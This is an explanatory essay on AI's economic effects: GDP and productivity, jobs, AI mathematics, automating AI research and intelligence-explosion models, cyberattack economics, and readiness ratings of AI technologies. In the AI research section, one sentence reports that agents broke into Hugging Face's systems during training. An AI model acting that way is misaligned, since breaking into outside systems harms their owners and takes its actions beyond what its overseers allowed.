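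Most of the disagreement comes from imports. GDP counts only what a country produces. When an American company buys $100 million of servers from abroad, statisticians add $100 million to investment and subtract $100 million for imports, so the purchase itself leaves GDP unchanged. The 92% figure counted the investment without subtracting the imports. Computer equipment makes up about three-quarters of the cost of a data centre, and American chip companies make many of their products in Asia.

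Subtracting these imports from GDP only cancels spending that the investment figure already includes, so it is misleading to describe them as a drag on growth, as some economists do.

Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, made a new estimate that allows for imports. It uses the Federal Reserve's main economic model, a set of 284 equations, to compare the actual economy with one that had no data-centre boom. By the third quarter of 2026, data-centre investment was above its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP. Furman assumed that 75% of the extra spending went on imports, which leaves:

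1.3% × 0.25 ≈ 0.3% of GDP

The model's estimate is also about 0.3%, though it includes effects on the rest of the economy. Extra spending raises demand, but it also leads the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates, which holds back investment in housing. The boom in share prices added about another 0.3%, because people spend more when their shares gain value. Together, data centres and share prices raised GDP by about 0.6% and lowered the unemployment rate by about 0.3 percentage points.

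These effects depend on continued spending. If data-centre investment stays at the level Furman expects by the end of 2026, it will raise GDP by about 0.45% by the end of 2028. If the building boom ended and share prices lost their AI gains, growth would be about half a percentage point lower the next year and a quarter point lower the year after. Furman warns that these estimates come from only one model, and that the true import share could be higher, which would make the effect smaller.

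This kind of growth isn't evidence that AI is useful, because building a data centre adds the same amount to GDP whether or not anyone uses it. The simulation leaves out any productivity gains from AI, and Furman calls the signs of such gains "debatable and not large".

### The dispute over productivity

Early in 2026 Erik Brynjolfsson, the Stanford economist who helped develop the productivity J-curve, estimated that US labour productivity (output per hour of work) had grown by about 2.7% in 2025. He argued that firms were starting to benefit from their earlier investments. The Economist estimated growth of only about 1.9%, slightly below the long-run average of 2%.

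*Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity*, in The Decoder, reports that the higher estimate drew on the government's downward revision of job growth by about 403,000 and on fourth-quarter GDP growth of 3.7%. The US has roughly 160 million jobs, so the revision would raise output per worker by about 0.25%.

The GDP figure matters more. Official data published on 20 February put fourth-quarter growth at an annual rate of 1.4%, partly because of a government shutdown. That is 2.3 points below Brynjolfsson's figure, so output at the end of the year was almost 0.6% lower than his figure implied. The Economist used the official GDP data and an estimate of total hours worked. If Brynjolfsson compared the end of 2025 with the end of 2024, the lower GDP figure explains most of the gap between the two estimates.

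Brynjolfsson's point about labour held up better. In March the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) lowered its figures for hours worked in every quarter from the second quarter of 2024 to the third quarter of 2025. It left output unchanged, so measured productivity rose.

Even 2.7% growth wouldn't show that AI was responsible. The Economist points out that tighter immigration policy removed many workers from farming and construction, where output per worker is relatively low. Suppose 90 workers each produce $100 of goods an hour and ten others each produce $50, so average productivity is $95 an hour. If five of the less productive workers leave, the average rises by 2.5%, to about $97.40, though nobody produces more than before.

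Investment can also raise output per hour without any improvement in methods, because people produce more when they have more equipment. Researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco removed the effect of investment and found that the remaining growth, known as growth in total factor productivity, was close to zero, according to The Economist. Measures of this kind can also remove cyclical effects, such as staff and machines working harder when demand is strong.

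The economist Ilian Mihov reached a similar conclusion, telling the Chinese business outlet Yicai in July 2026 that the labour productivity growth of 2024 and 2025 hadn't come from total factor productivity, which then fell in 2026. Total factor productivity is a better test than labour productivity of whether firms are getting more from the same people and machines. But it may miss part of AI's contribution, because data centres count as equipment and the measure attributes some of what they produce to investment.

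The Economist also estimated AI's effect from how much people use it. Between late 2024 and mid-2025, the share of working hours that involved generative AI rose by 1.6 percentage points. A review of studies in real workplaces found average productivity gains of 15 to 30%. The contribution to growth is therefore between:

1.6 × 0.15 ≈ 0.24 and 1.6 × 0.30 ≈ 0.48 percentage points

The Economist considers this too generous, because it assumes that people put all the time they save to good use. Executives report even smaller gains. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, nine in ten said AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity over the past three years. They expected it to add 1.4% over the next three, or just under half a percentage point a year. These forecasts warrant some caution, because Baslandze and colleagues found that measured gains lag behind the gains executives perceive.

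More recent data give little support to the idea of a productivity harvest. Productivity rose 2.1% between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. The higher figure in the Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) comes from the same data, but it is one quarter's growth of about 0.9% converted to an annual rate. Single quarters vary too much to show a trend, and the annualized quarterly rate was 5.2% a year earlier.

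Whether 2.1% is high depends on the comparison. It is well above the previous decade's average of 1.4%, which Brynjolfsson used as his baseline, but close to The Economist's long-run average of 2%. It is also close to the average of 2.2% a year since late 2019, even though firms now use much more AI than they did for most of that period.

Carollo and colleagues conclude that the recent pickup in productivity mostly reflects factors that predate the spread of generative AI. Furman told Yicai that AI may have contributed about half a percentage point in total since 2019. The data are consistent with a contribution of that size or a smaller one. Gains from AI large enough to matter nationally should push growth well above its average since 2019, and that hasn't happened yet.

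### Young workers and missing jobs

The most careful evidence that AI affects jobs concerns young workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford used payroll records to compare occupations that are more and less exposed to AI. They found noticeably fewer young workers in the most exposed occupations, as MindLounge's *Where did the first rung go?* (2026) explains. Employers were hiring fewer of them, not firing them. The Decoder puts the drop at roughly 16%.

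Comparing occupations helps rule out a general slump. If the number of young programmers falls by 20% and the number of young nurses by 4%, a weak economy might explain a 4% fall in both, but something else must explain the remaining 16 points for programmers. The Stanford team also compared occupations within the same firm, which rules out causes that affected all of a firm's staff equally.

The comparison can't rule out causes that affected only the exposed occupations. Many technology companies hired too many people during the pandemic and then cut back. If they hired too many programmers in particular, the number of young programmers would have fallen afterwards even without AI.

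AI could affect this group greatly and still have little effect on the whole economy. If the group makes up 2% of all workers and shrinks by 16%, total employment falls by only about 0.3%, even if nobody finds another job. Yale's Budget Lab has found little evidence that AI is disrupting US employment overall, according to Observer's *Barclays’ A.I. Bet Signals a New Era for Corporate Hiring* (2026). Carollo and colleagues find some effect on early-career workers and a few narrow occupations, but small and mixed effects on the labour market as a whole.

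A November 2026 report by two research groups, the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, gives a much larger estimate. It extends the 2005–19 trend in white-collar employment to the present and compares it with actual employment. According to *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026), there are 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than the trend's projection of about 33.4 million. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

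This design is weaker than the Stanford one because it assumes the old trend would have continued. White-collar employment is about 4.5% below that trend, and a slowdown in growth of 0.7 percentage points a year after 2019, for any reason, would account for the whole gap. The decline is also measured from one month after GPT-4's release, when hardly any firm could have reorganised around it, so AI is unlikely to have caused the start of the decline.

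The report's figures on job advertisements fit the AI explanation better. In the year to June 2026, the share of postings for entry-level jobs in industries that use a lot of AI was 3 to 8% below its 2021–2026 average. Across the broader economy, that share barely changed. But the AI-heavy industries may have hired an unusually large number of beginners in 2021 and 2022, which would raise the average and make the latest year look worse.

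The researchers name higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as other possible causes. Executives' answers also make it hard to attribute most of the 1.5 million missing jobs to AI. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment so far. On average, they expected AI to cut jobs at their firms by 0.7% over the next three years. A cut of that size across the whole US workforce would be about 1.1 million jobs, fewer than the number already missing.

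Surveys could miss some of the effect, though, because a manager who leaves a junior post unfilled may not think of that as a job lost to AI. In the Census study, only 2% of firms reported that AI had reduced their number of employees. Among the small businesses in the Goldman Sachs survey that used AI, 6% had cut staff because of it and 5% had added some.

Company announcements can overstate AI's role in job cuts. In October 2026 Barclays said it would cut around 5,000 jobs, about 5% of its staff, as it expanded its use of AI. But its chief executive called AI "the icing on the cake, not the cake". The Budget Lab's executive director suspects that some companies blame AI for cuts that have more to do with tariffs or interest rates. Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* reports that a Wall Street Journal survey found economists almost evenly divided on whether AI was already reducing employment.

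Labour's share of output fell to 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since records began in 1947, according to The Tribune. This is another hint of change, because the share would fall if AI were replacing paid work. But it can also fall because profits rise for unrelated reasons, and it doesn't show which workers AI has replaced, if any.

### How large an effect national data could detect

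By the rule behind Acemoglu's calculation, a sector with 5% of output must raise its own productivity by 10% to add half a percentage point to the national figure:

0.05 × 10% = 0.5%

Software, which makes up about 2% of GDP, would need to improve by 25% within a year to add half a point to that year's growth. If a sector that makes up 5% of GDP took five years to improve by 10%, it would add only 0.1 points a year. Nobody could detect so small an effect in these figures, because two careful estimates for the same year differed by 0.8 points.

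Averaging over several years helps, but slowly. Suppose annual productivity growth typically strays by 1 percentage point from its average for reasons unrelated to AI, and each year is independent of the last. An average over *n* years then typically strays by 1/√*n* points. If we want an effect to be at least twice as large as this error before we trust it, the waiting times are:

| AI's effect on annual growth | Years needed to detect it |
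|---|---|
| 0.1 percentage points | 400 |
| 0.5 percentage points | 16 |
| 1 percentage point | 4 |
| 2 percentage points | 1 |

Even these times are optimistic, because they assume that economists know how fast productivity would have grown without AI. National data might therefore never show whether Acemoglu's estimate of less than 0.1 points a year is right. The Economist's upper estimate of half a point is also too small to confirm with the few years of data since ChatGPT appeared.

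Very large effects would be obvious in the national data, even allowing for later revisions. In the high scenario of Korinek and colleagues, for example, GDP grows by 15% a year by 2030. Productivity growth of 2.1% is therefore good evidence that AI hasn't yet transformed the US economy as a whole. It is much weaker evidence about individual sectors, because a 10% gain in one sector could be clear in that sector's own figures and still be almost invisible in the national ones.

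National accounts also miss some benefits. If someone uses a free chatbot to understand a medical diagnosis, GDP doesn't record the value of the explanation. If the chatbot replaces a paid consultation, GDP may even fall, though the patient has saved money and may be just as well informed.

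## When a narrow achievement has large effects

A technology can change one field long before national statistics show it. Some narrow technologies have changed far more than one field, which is hard to reconcile with the 2020 statement that only a technology that is both broad and ready is really transformative. Nuclear weapons have hardly any uses, yet they changed how great powers think about war. In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone also mention mass surveillance, which could permanently strengthen authoritarian governments against dissent, though they think this depends more on politics than on technology. Facial recognition can be used for such surveillance, and in 2020 it was far from ready at its broadest level.

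These examples don't quite refute the statement, because "really transformative" meant change on the scale of the industrial revolution, and the examples involve irreversible change mainly in one domain. The harder test is whether a narrow ability can have large effects outside its own field. It might if many people build on its results, if it helps produce better versions of itself, or if it makes some kind of damage easy to cause.

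### AlphaFold

Proteins carry out most functions in living cells, and a protein's shape largely determines what it can do. Finding one shape by experiment can take months or years. AlphaFold, a program from Google DeepMind, predicts the shape from the sequence of amino acids that make up the protein. In an international contest in 2020, most of its predictions were about as accurate as experimental results.

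By 2022, DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute had published more than 200 million protein structures predicted by AlphaFold. Biologists had worked out roughly 200,000 by experiment in the previous half-century. When two of AlphaFold's developers shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 2024, more than two million people in 190 countries had used it, for problems as different as antibiotic resistance and enzymes that break down plastic. The number of users is good evidence that AlphaFold is useful, but it doesn't measure how much AlphaFold speeds up their research.

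In drug development, any effect on patients takes much longer. Knowing a protein's shape helps chemists look for a molecule that fits it, but they still have to find out whether the molecule is safe and effective. Suppose a new drug takes 12 years to develop and chemists spend one of those years working out the protein's shape. Eliminating that year would shorten development by only about 8%.

AlphaFold would matter more if it helped chemists choose better drug candidates. About nine in ten drugs that enter clinical trials fail, so raising the success rate from 10% to 20% would double the number of new drugs from the same trials. But a drug often fails because it is toxic or because the protein it targets matters little to the disease, and the protein's shape may not reveal either problem. A new drug usually takes 10 to 15 years from discovery to approval, so a drug that chemists began designing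 from the 2022 database would probably reach patients in the 2030s.

AlphaFold does only one job, predicting protein structures, but it is influential because many people need that job done. Its effects are limited because most of those people have other slow work to finish before anyone benefits.

### Mathematics

AI's achievements in mathematics are greater than AlphaFold's by most standards, but so far they have had much less effect outside the field. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers by an unreleased model. *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that the model solved 372 of about 4,000 problems, using the equivalent of about three hours of reasoning for each solution. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers.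 *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (thezvi) reports that other mathematicians have since verified the proof with Lean, a program that checks every logical step.

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) measures the change using open problems ranked by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were resolved in six months, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a single year was four. Counterexamples, which can settle a problem without much theory, made up only a fifth of AI's results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

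This ranking reflects how much mathematicians discuss a problem, which has little to do with how much anyone would pay for the answer. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* argues that the breakthroughs don't yet matter to most people's lives, and even the results with obvious uses support that view.

Multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers, takes up much of the world's computing power. OpenAI's model found a method that needs about *n*^2.25 steps for two *n*-by-*n* grids, down from the previous record of about *n*^2.37. But according to an assessment quoted in *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026), nobody has found a case where the new method is faster in practice.

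The exponent describes how the work grows with the size of the grid, but doesn't include any fixed multiplier. Suppose the ordinary method takes *n*³ steps and the new one takes a million times *n*^2.25. The new method takes fewer steps only if *n*^0.75 is more than a million, which means a grid with over 100 million rows. A smaller multiplier would make it useful on much smaller grids, so later improvements could matter a great deal.

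Other results might have uses that nobody has thought of yet. Leonhard Euler proved the theorem behind RSA encryption in the 18th century, about 200 years before anyone used it to protect messages. New mathematics could also weaken encryption, though The Week's *Mathspocalypse now* (2026) reported in October that there was no evidence AI had come close to breaking the problems that online encryption relies on.

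The effects are already large in mathematics. The Week reports that researchers have stopped ending their papers with open conjectures, to keep AI companies from collecting them. In September, 28 winners of the Fields Medal, the field's highest prize, warned in a letter that using open problems to test AI could close lines of research without producing new techniques or understanding. More than 8,000 colleagues signed the letter.

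Generality helped to produce these results. OpenAI used one model across the whole field, mostly with a single prompt, whereas DeepMind built AlphaFold for one task. But the economic effect of the theorems depends on engineers finding uses for them, however general the system that produced them.

The proofs may matter more for what they imply about AI research. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk whom thezvi quotes, argues that the same methods should make AI very good at anything people can test, including improving AI. But a new way of training AI can be harder to test than a proof, which a checker can definitively accept or reject with little computation. Training experiments can be expensive, and an idea that works on a small model may fail on a large one.

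### AI that does AI research

The leading AI companies employ only thousands of researchers, but their work produces better AI, which can then do more of the research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses "intelligence explosion" for a feedback loop that compresses years of progress into months or less. It focuses on software because a company can put a better model to work on research almost immediately, while making better chips may require a new factory that takes years to build.

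AI does a growing share of this work. Anthropic reported that AI completed 26% of its research and development with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. In October, the average OpenAI researcher ran agents for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026).

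The success rate of OpenAI's agents on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled between March and October, to 46%. Part of the rise may come from researchers changing which tasks they delegate. If they keep the hardest ones for themselves, the rate goes up even with the same model. The rate also varies by type of work. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) lists 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

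In a survey of 101 OpenAI researchers, the median respondent would give up 40% of their team's staff, or 30% of its computing power, to keep the company's AI agents for three months (iXBT, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, 2026). These trades were hypothetical, but they suggest that respondents valued a given share of computing power more than the same share of staff.

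Most of the important ideas still come from people. Pre-training researchers, who work on the first and largest stage of training, credited people with all the core ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, they said they developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One researcher's idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a change.

Greater use of agents doesn't necessarily mean faster progress. On OpenAI's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, leading models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to iXBT. Epoch AI's figure is 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's figure is about 17% higher, while agent use rose 11-fold. The two figures can't isolate what the agents contributed, because they cover different periods and much of the rise in agent use is too recent to have affected released models. But they show no sign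 yet of explosive progress.

### Choosing experiments and choosing problems

A researcher needs to know which experiments are worth running. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests this skill separately from programming by giving AI models eight open-ended research tasks. The model designs the experiments and interprets the results, while the same coding agent does the programming for every model. Each run ends after 40 hours of computing on an H100, a powerful AI chip, or 120 hours of elapsed time.

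They recruited 24 human experts, at least two per task, and compared each model with the best expert attempt. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient, needing about 43% as much experimental computing to reach the same score. It also cost about a thirtieth as much per run. The confidence interval for efficiency is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, but lies entirely above the expert level of 1.

The leading models' efficiency has doubled every 3 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. Their final scores have not accelerated and still double about every 14.6 months. These trends can both hold if extra computing adds little towards the end of a run. For example, if an expert scores 60 after 17 hours and 63 after 40, a model that scores 63 after 17 hours is about 2.4 times as efficient but only 3 points ahead. The efficiency trend is the relevant one if computing is scarce,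 but it does not show that the models' discoveries are improving at the same rate.

*TasteVal* starts from a problem that somebody has already chosen. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a less structured test. Two research teams provided the main questions from their unpublished papers, and AI agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to answer them. The teams rejected both of the agents' papers. The agents had proposed directions that impressed the reviewers, but abandoned them after weak tests on poor or artificial data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within a day and left half of their budget for using AI models unspent.

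Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. Still, the agents' records show a failure of judgement. Such agents could help a company a lot, but the company would still need people to decide what to pursue.

### The condition for acceleration

Whether AI research speeds up depends on two opposing forces. Better AI adds to the research workforce, but further improvements become harder to find. Let *A* be the quality of AI software and *R* the amount of research effort, and suppose that:

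improvement per month = *A*^*p* × *R*^*q*

The exponent *q* is usually below 1 because researchers duplicate some of one another's work. The exponent *p* describes how earlier progress affects later progress, and a lower value means that new improvements are harder to find. If AI does all the research, software that is twice as good provides twice as much effort, so *R* grows in proportion to *A*. Leaving out a constant, the improvement per month becomes *A*^(*p* + *q*). Dividing by *A* gives the growth rate:

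growth rate = *A*^(*p* + *q* − 1)

As *A* rises, the growth rate rises if *p* + *q* is above 1 and falls if it is below 1. If the first doubling of *A* takes three months, later doublings take:

| | *p* + *q* = 0.9 | *p* + *q* = 1 | *p* + *q* = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth doubling | 4.0 months | 3 months | 1.7 months |
| Tenth doubling | 5.6 months | 3 months | 0.9 months |

In the last column, infinitely many doublings would fit into about 23 months. Nothing physical can improve like that, so some other limit must apply, and we can't use the formula to predict how good AI would be by then.

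The condition is much harder to meet if people still do part of the research. Suppose *p* is 0.5 and *q* is 0.7, which add up to 1.2. If slow human work makes effort grow only with the square root of *A*, *q* counts half as much. The total is then 0.5 + 0.35 = 0.85, and growth slows down.

Researchers estimate the strength of the loop from past progress. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* explains the usual reasoning, which is that if algorithm quality has grown faster than the research inputs behind it, the returns to research are strong enough for an explosion. Dividing the first growth rate by the second gives *r*, which is *q*/(1 − *p*) in the notation above. If *p* is below 1, *r* is above 1 whenever *p* + *q* is.

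Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. They calculate that if *r* stayed at those levels after full automation, and nothing else held research back, progress would be ten times as fast within about 18 months. The estimates are very uncertain. They also come from a period when companies were buying more chips as well as hiring more people, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have depended on the chips.

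### What could stop the loop

Computing power is the most serious constraint. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) examines whether extra thinking can replace experiments. If neither can easily replace the other, a million more AI researchers will soon be waiting for the same chips. This is the bottleneck problem from the economic models, within a single industry.

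According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that software alone can't cause an explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Nobody yet knows whether they have to. Small experiments can sometimes predict how large models will behave, and better research might make those predictions more reliable. The *TasteVal* result is also relevant, because a researcher who is 2.3 times as efficient can do as much with 100 chips as a less skilful one can with 230.

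Time is another constraint, because a large training run can take three months or more and some research has to be done in sequence. People can also interrupt the loop on purpose. OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026).

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin et al., 2026) extends the condition to several connected industries. Better software can help engineers design better chips, which speed up software research, and higher output pays for more research of every kind. Growth becomes explosive if these loops together outweigh diminishing returns. In one simulation, fully automating software research and just 5% of research elsewhere leads to infinite growth within six years. Bottlenecks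 don't prevent this if automation advances fast enough, but we can't tell from the simulation whether it will.

Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* puts the chance that software alone could sustain acceleration at about 50%, compared with about 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. These figures are judgements, not measurements. They suggest a trade-off, because the loop most likely to keep accelerating also needs factories, so it would be slower and require AI to do a much wider range of work.

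There is still no good estimate of how close the whole system is to the threshold. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) leaves estimating the condition with economic feedback to future work. Chan and colleagues think AI's contribution hasn't reached the threshold but is probably getting close.

So to start such a loop, AI has to be good at nearly everything in one job, including choosing problems, but not at every job. For the loop to transform society, it would also have to produce systems that are useful outside AI research. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that even those systems might not speed up other technology much if that work had to wait for laboratory experiments, special materials and regulators.

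### Cyberattacks

A technology for causing damage can have large effects even if it is narrow and unreliable. Unlike a hospital, a criminal may be able to use a system that fails 99 times out of 100, because most of the failures have little consequence for the criminal.

Suppose one attempted break-in in 200 succeeds and brings in $50,000. If each attempt costs $1,000 in labour, a success costs $200,000 on average and the attacker loses money. If AI reduces the cost of an attempt to $100, a success costs $20,000 and leaves a profit of $30,000. Attackers would then have a reason to make thousands of attempts, even though the attacks are no more sophisticated than before.

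The effects could be much larger between states. Chan and colleagues warn that an intelligence explosion could let a state turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, for instance in cyberspace. They also note that AI could become superhuman in cybersecurity long before it is superhuman in general.

The 2020 statement therefore applies poorly to damage, since attackers could do serious harm with tools that would never qualify for TRL 9. Generality also mostly doesn't matter here, although a general model saves criminals from building their own. The scale of the harm depends more on how few resources an attempt takes and how many organisations have left the same weakness open.

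Cheaper attacks wouldn't necessarily cause irreversible change, because defenders can use AI too. Chan and colleagues expect that attack and defence could keep pace with each other in largely digital fields, unlike in biology, where a virus spreads by itself but somebody has to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each person. But a software patch protects only the organisations that install it, and a small firm without security staff may take months to do so.

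## What became of the technologies rated in 2020

The 2020 charts are now six years old, so we can compare them with what has happened since. The forecast covered speech recognition, facial recognition, text recognition and self-driving cars. Machine translation and virtual assistants are worth adding because language models have since changed both. We should score the charts separately on how well they helped people foresee changes in readiness and on whether large change followed once a technology was both broad and ready.

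The 2020 ratings were a poor guide to readiness in the most important case, because the curve for assistants suggested slow progress just before assistants improved enormously. It is too early to judge how well the ratings predicted large change, since assistants are the only one of the six technologies that has clearly become both broad and ready, and that happened only a few years ago.

### The ratings in 2020 and 2022

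The table gives the TRL of each level, from narrowest to broadest. Where a chart's caption differs from the main text, the table uses the TRL in the text.

| Technology | 2020 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | 9, 9, 3–7, 1–3 | Same |
| Text recognition | 9, 9, 5–9, 2–6 | Same |
| Facial recognition | 9, 7–9, 1–3 | 9, 9, 5–9, 3–5, 1–4 |
| Self-driving cars | 9, 9, 9, 8, 5–7, 1–3 | 9, 9, 9, 5–9, 4–7, 2–4 |
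| Machine translation | 9, 9, 9, 1–3, 1 | Same |
| Virtual assistants | 9, 7–9, 1–3 | Same |

Four of the six sets of ratings stayed the same in 2022, but this is weak evidence that nothing had improved, because Martínez-Plumed and colleagues may not have reassessed them. They reused most of the text of those chapters almost word for word, including its contradictions. For example, both editions rate free-form handwriting at TRL 5 to 9 in the main text and 2 to 6 under the chart.

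Speech recognition has advanced since then. Its third level requires a system to transcribe open conversation, tell the speakers apart, and handle noise and accents. Video-meeting programs now transcribe conversations and label who spoke, so at least part of that level is at TRL 9. The top level is harder to judge because it also includes inferring what a speaker means from tone and pauses.

The translation scale has a different problem because its upper levels mostly measure quality. Level 3 is fully automatic translation of low quality, which reached TRL 9 with products such as Google Translate. Level 4 is high-quality translation in restricted fields, and level 5 is high-quality translation of anything, including novels, which Martínez-Plumed and colleagues considered utopian in the short or medium term. Google Translate accepts text on any subject, so level 3 covers more subjects than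 level 4. Machine translation was therefore already broad and ready in 2020, but it wasn't very good.

### Facial recognition and the moving scale

In 2020, the top level for facial recognition required a system to work in poor light, from odd angles and with partly hidden faces, and to be equally accurate for people of any race or sex. In 2022, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues split these requirements across three levels. They rated recognising people in crowded public places at TRL 5 to 9, doing so without demographic bias at 3 to 5, and doing so when people wear medical masks at 1 to 4.

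Some of the apparent rise from TRL 1–3 to 5–9 therefore came from moving the hardest requirements to new levels. Some of it was real, because developers had built systems that could search photographs of more than 8 million people in tests by the US standards institute NIST. The mask level shows how events can change what people expect of a technology, since hardly anyone had asked for systems that recognise masked faces before the pandemic. When NIST tested about 200 systems on faces with digitally added masks, even the newer ones failed to recognise 10 to 40% of the faces.

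NIST also found that false match rates could differ by a factor of up to 100 between races. If a system wrongly matches one person in 100,000 from one group and one in 1,000 from another, scanning 100,000 people from each group would produce about one false alarm for the first and 100 for the second. A police force that acted on every alarm would stop far more innocent people from the second group, even if the system's average accuracy was high.

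The law also affected the ratings. In 2022, large surveillance systems were running in China, India and Uruguay, while in Europe and the United States a system needed approval before it could count as TRL 8. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues exclude regulatory delays and social acceptance from their study, but both influenced this rating. A readiness rating that depends on approval already includes a step towards adoption, which makes it a better predictor of social change but a worse measure of the technology itself.

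### Driverless cars

At the fifth of the six levels for self-driving cars, a car needs no driver within set conditions, such as a particular area or type of weather. Cars at this level were rated TRL 5 to 7 in 2020. The 2022 edition rates them 4 to 7, most commonly 5, and reports that no commercial system of this kind existed anywhere because the law didn't support one.

The same chapter reports that Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had been running driverless taxis in the suburbs of Phoenix since late 2020. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues call this one of the greatest achievements in autonomous driving so far. Their 2020 rule was to rate the best existing system, so a taxi service open to the public should have earned a TRL of 8 or 9, but they lowered the rating just as the technology was entering service.

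Waymo has grown quickly since. It first passed 250,000 paid rides a week in April 2025 and reached 500,000 less than a year later (InsideEVs, *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year*). By September 2026 it served 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). The next month it added nearly 250 square miles of coverage in five areas within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

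The chart can't show this growth. A service in a few suburbs and a service in 14 cities both count as driverless within set conditions, so both would sit at TRL 9 on the same level. According to the 2022 edition, the top two levels differ mainly in the range of conditions a car can handle. Nearly all the growth that matters to passengers, from a local novelty to a national transport system, therefore happens within one level.

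The social effects of driverless cars are still small. They gave 1,528,823 rides in California in September, according to data from the state regulator (Hubbard, 2026). That is about 357,000 a week, or one for every 110 of the state's roughly 39 million residents. Waymo's co-chief executive predicted in February that the company would pass a million paid rides a week across the US by the end of the year (Claims Journal, 2026), which would still be only one for every 340 Americans.

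If weekly rides kept doubling every year from 500,000 in early 2026, they would reach 16 million by early 2031, or about one a week for every 21 Americans. That would be a large business, and many taxi drivers could lose their jobs, but most people would still travel some other way. The growth may be uneven. Waymo's co-chief executive said the company can sometimes go from mapping a city to selling rides there within months, but progress is much slower where a city or state has no rules for robotaxis.

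One measurable side effect of robotaxis is extra driving. Hubbard reports that Waymo's cars in California carry no passenger for nearly half of their miles. At that rate, a five-mile trip takes almost ten miles of driving, instead of the five someone would drive in their own car. Robotaxis could make traffic worse if they replace private cars. They would add less if they replaced ordinary taxis, which also drive around empty some of the time.

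### Virtual assistants and language models

Martínez-Plumed and colleagues singled out virtual assistants shortly before the 2020 forecast, though the forecast itself didn't name them. In their most perceptive remark about effects, they reasoned that companies could put an assistant on every device, and that assistants able to do a very wide range of tasks "may represent a major transformation in the years to come". But they rated such assistants at TRL 1 to 3, and by their own rule, the steep drop after level 2 meant there might be a long way to go.

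In 2022 they repeated that rating, but they also added a chapter on what they called massive multi-modal models, meaning large language models and similar systems that also handle images or sound. This new chart had three levels:

| Level | What the model can do | TRL in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Adapt to many language tasks, such as answering questions and summarising | High |
| 2 | Learn more complex tasks that also involve images, sound or other inputs | 3 to 5 |
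| 3 | Reason and use common sense | 1 to 3 |

According to this chapter, GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, could write essays, answer questions, translate and write computer code with results almost indistinguishable from a person's. This claim is hard to reconcile with other ratings in the same edition. If GPT-3 could translate that well, high-quality translation in restricted fields should have been rated above TRL 3. If it could answer questions on almost any subject, an assistant that converses on any topic was closer than its rating indicated.

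The chapter on programs that learn from demonstrations has the same problem. Its top level is a system that can learn a task in any field from very few examples. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues rated this level TRL 2 in both editions, saying they had found no evidence beyond a formulated concept. But their language-model chapter describes models that carry out new tasks after seeing only a few examples. They predicted that a system at the top level would transform the labour market and the work of programmers, and they didn't expect it to reach TRL 9 in the near future.

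OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. It could discuss almost any subject in ordinary language, and anyone with a web browser could try it. More than a billion people now use AI. Within a few years, open-ended conversation with a computer went from a research topic to something people rely on every day. It can reasonably be rated TRL 9.

It is less clear whether chatbots meet the rest of the top level for assistants, which also requires learning a user's routines and anticipating requests. Their popularity alone doesn't show that they do this reliably. Current models also prove theorems, which goes beyond the top level, since Martínez-Plumed and colleagues didn't expect even a top-level assistant to do complex reasoning.

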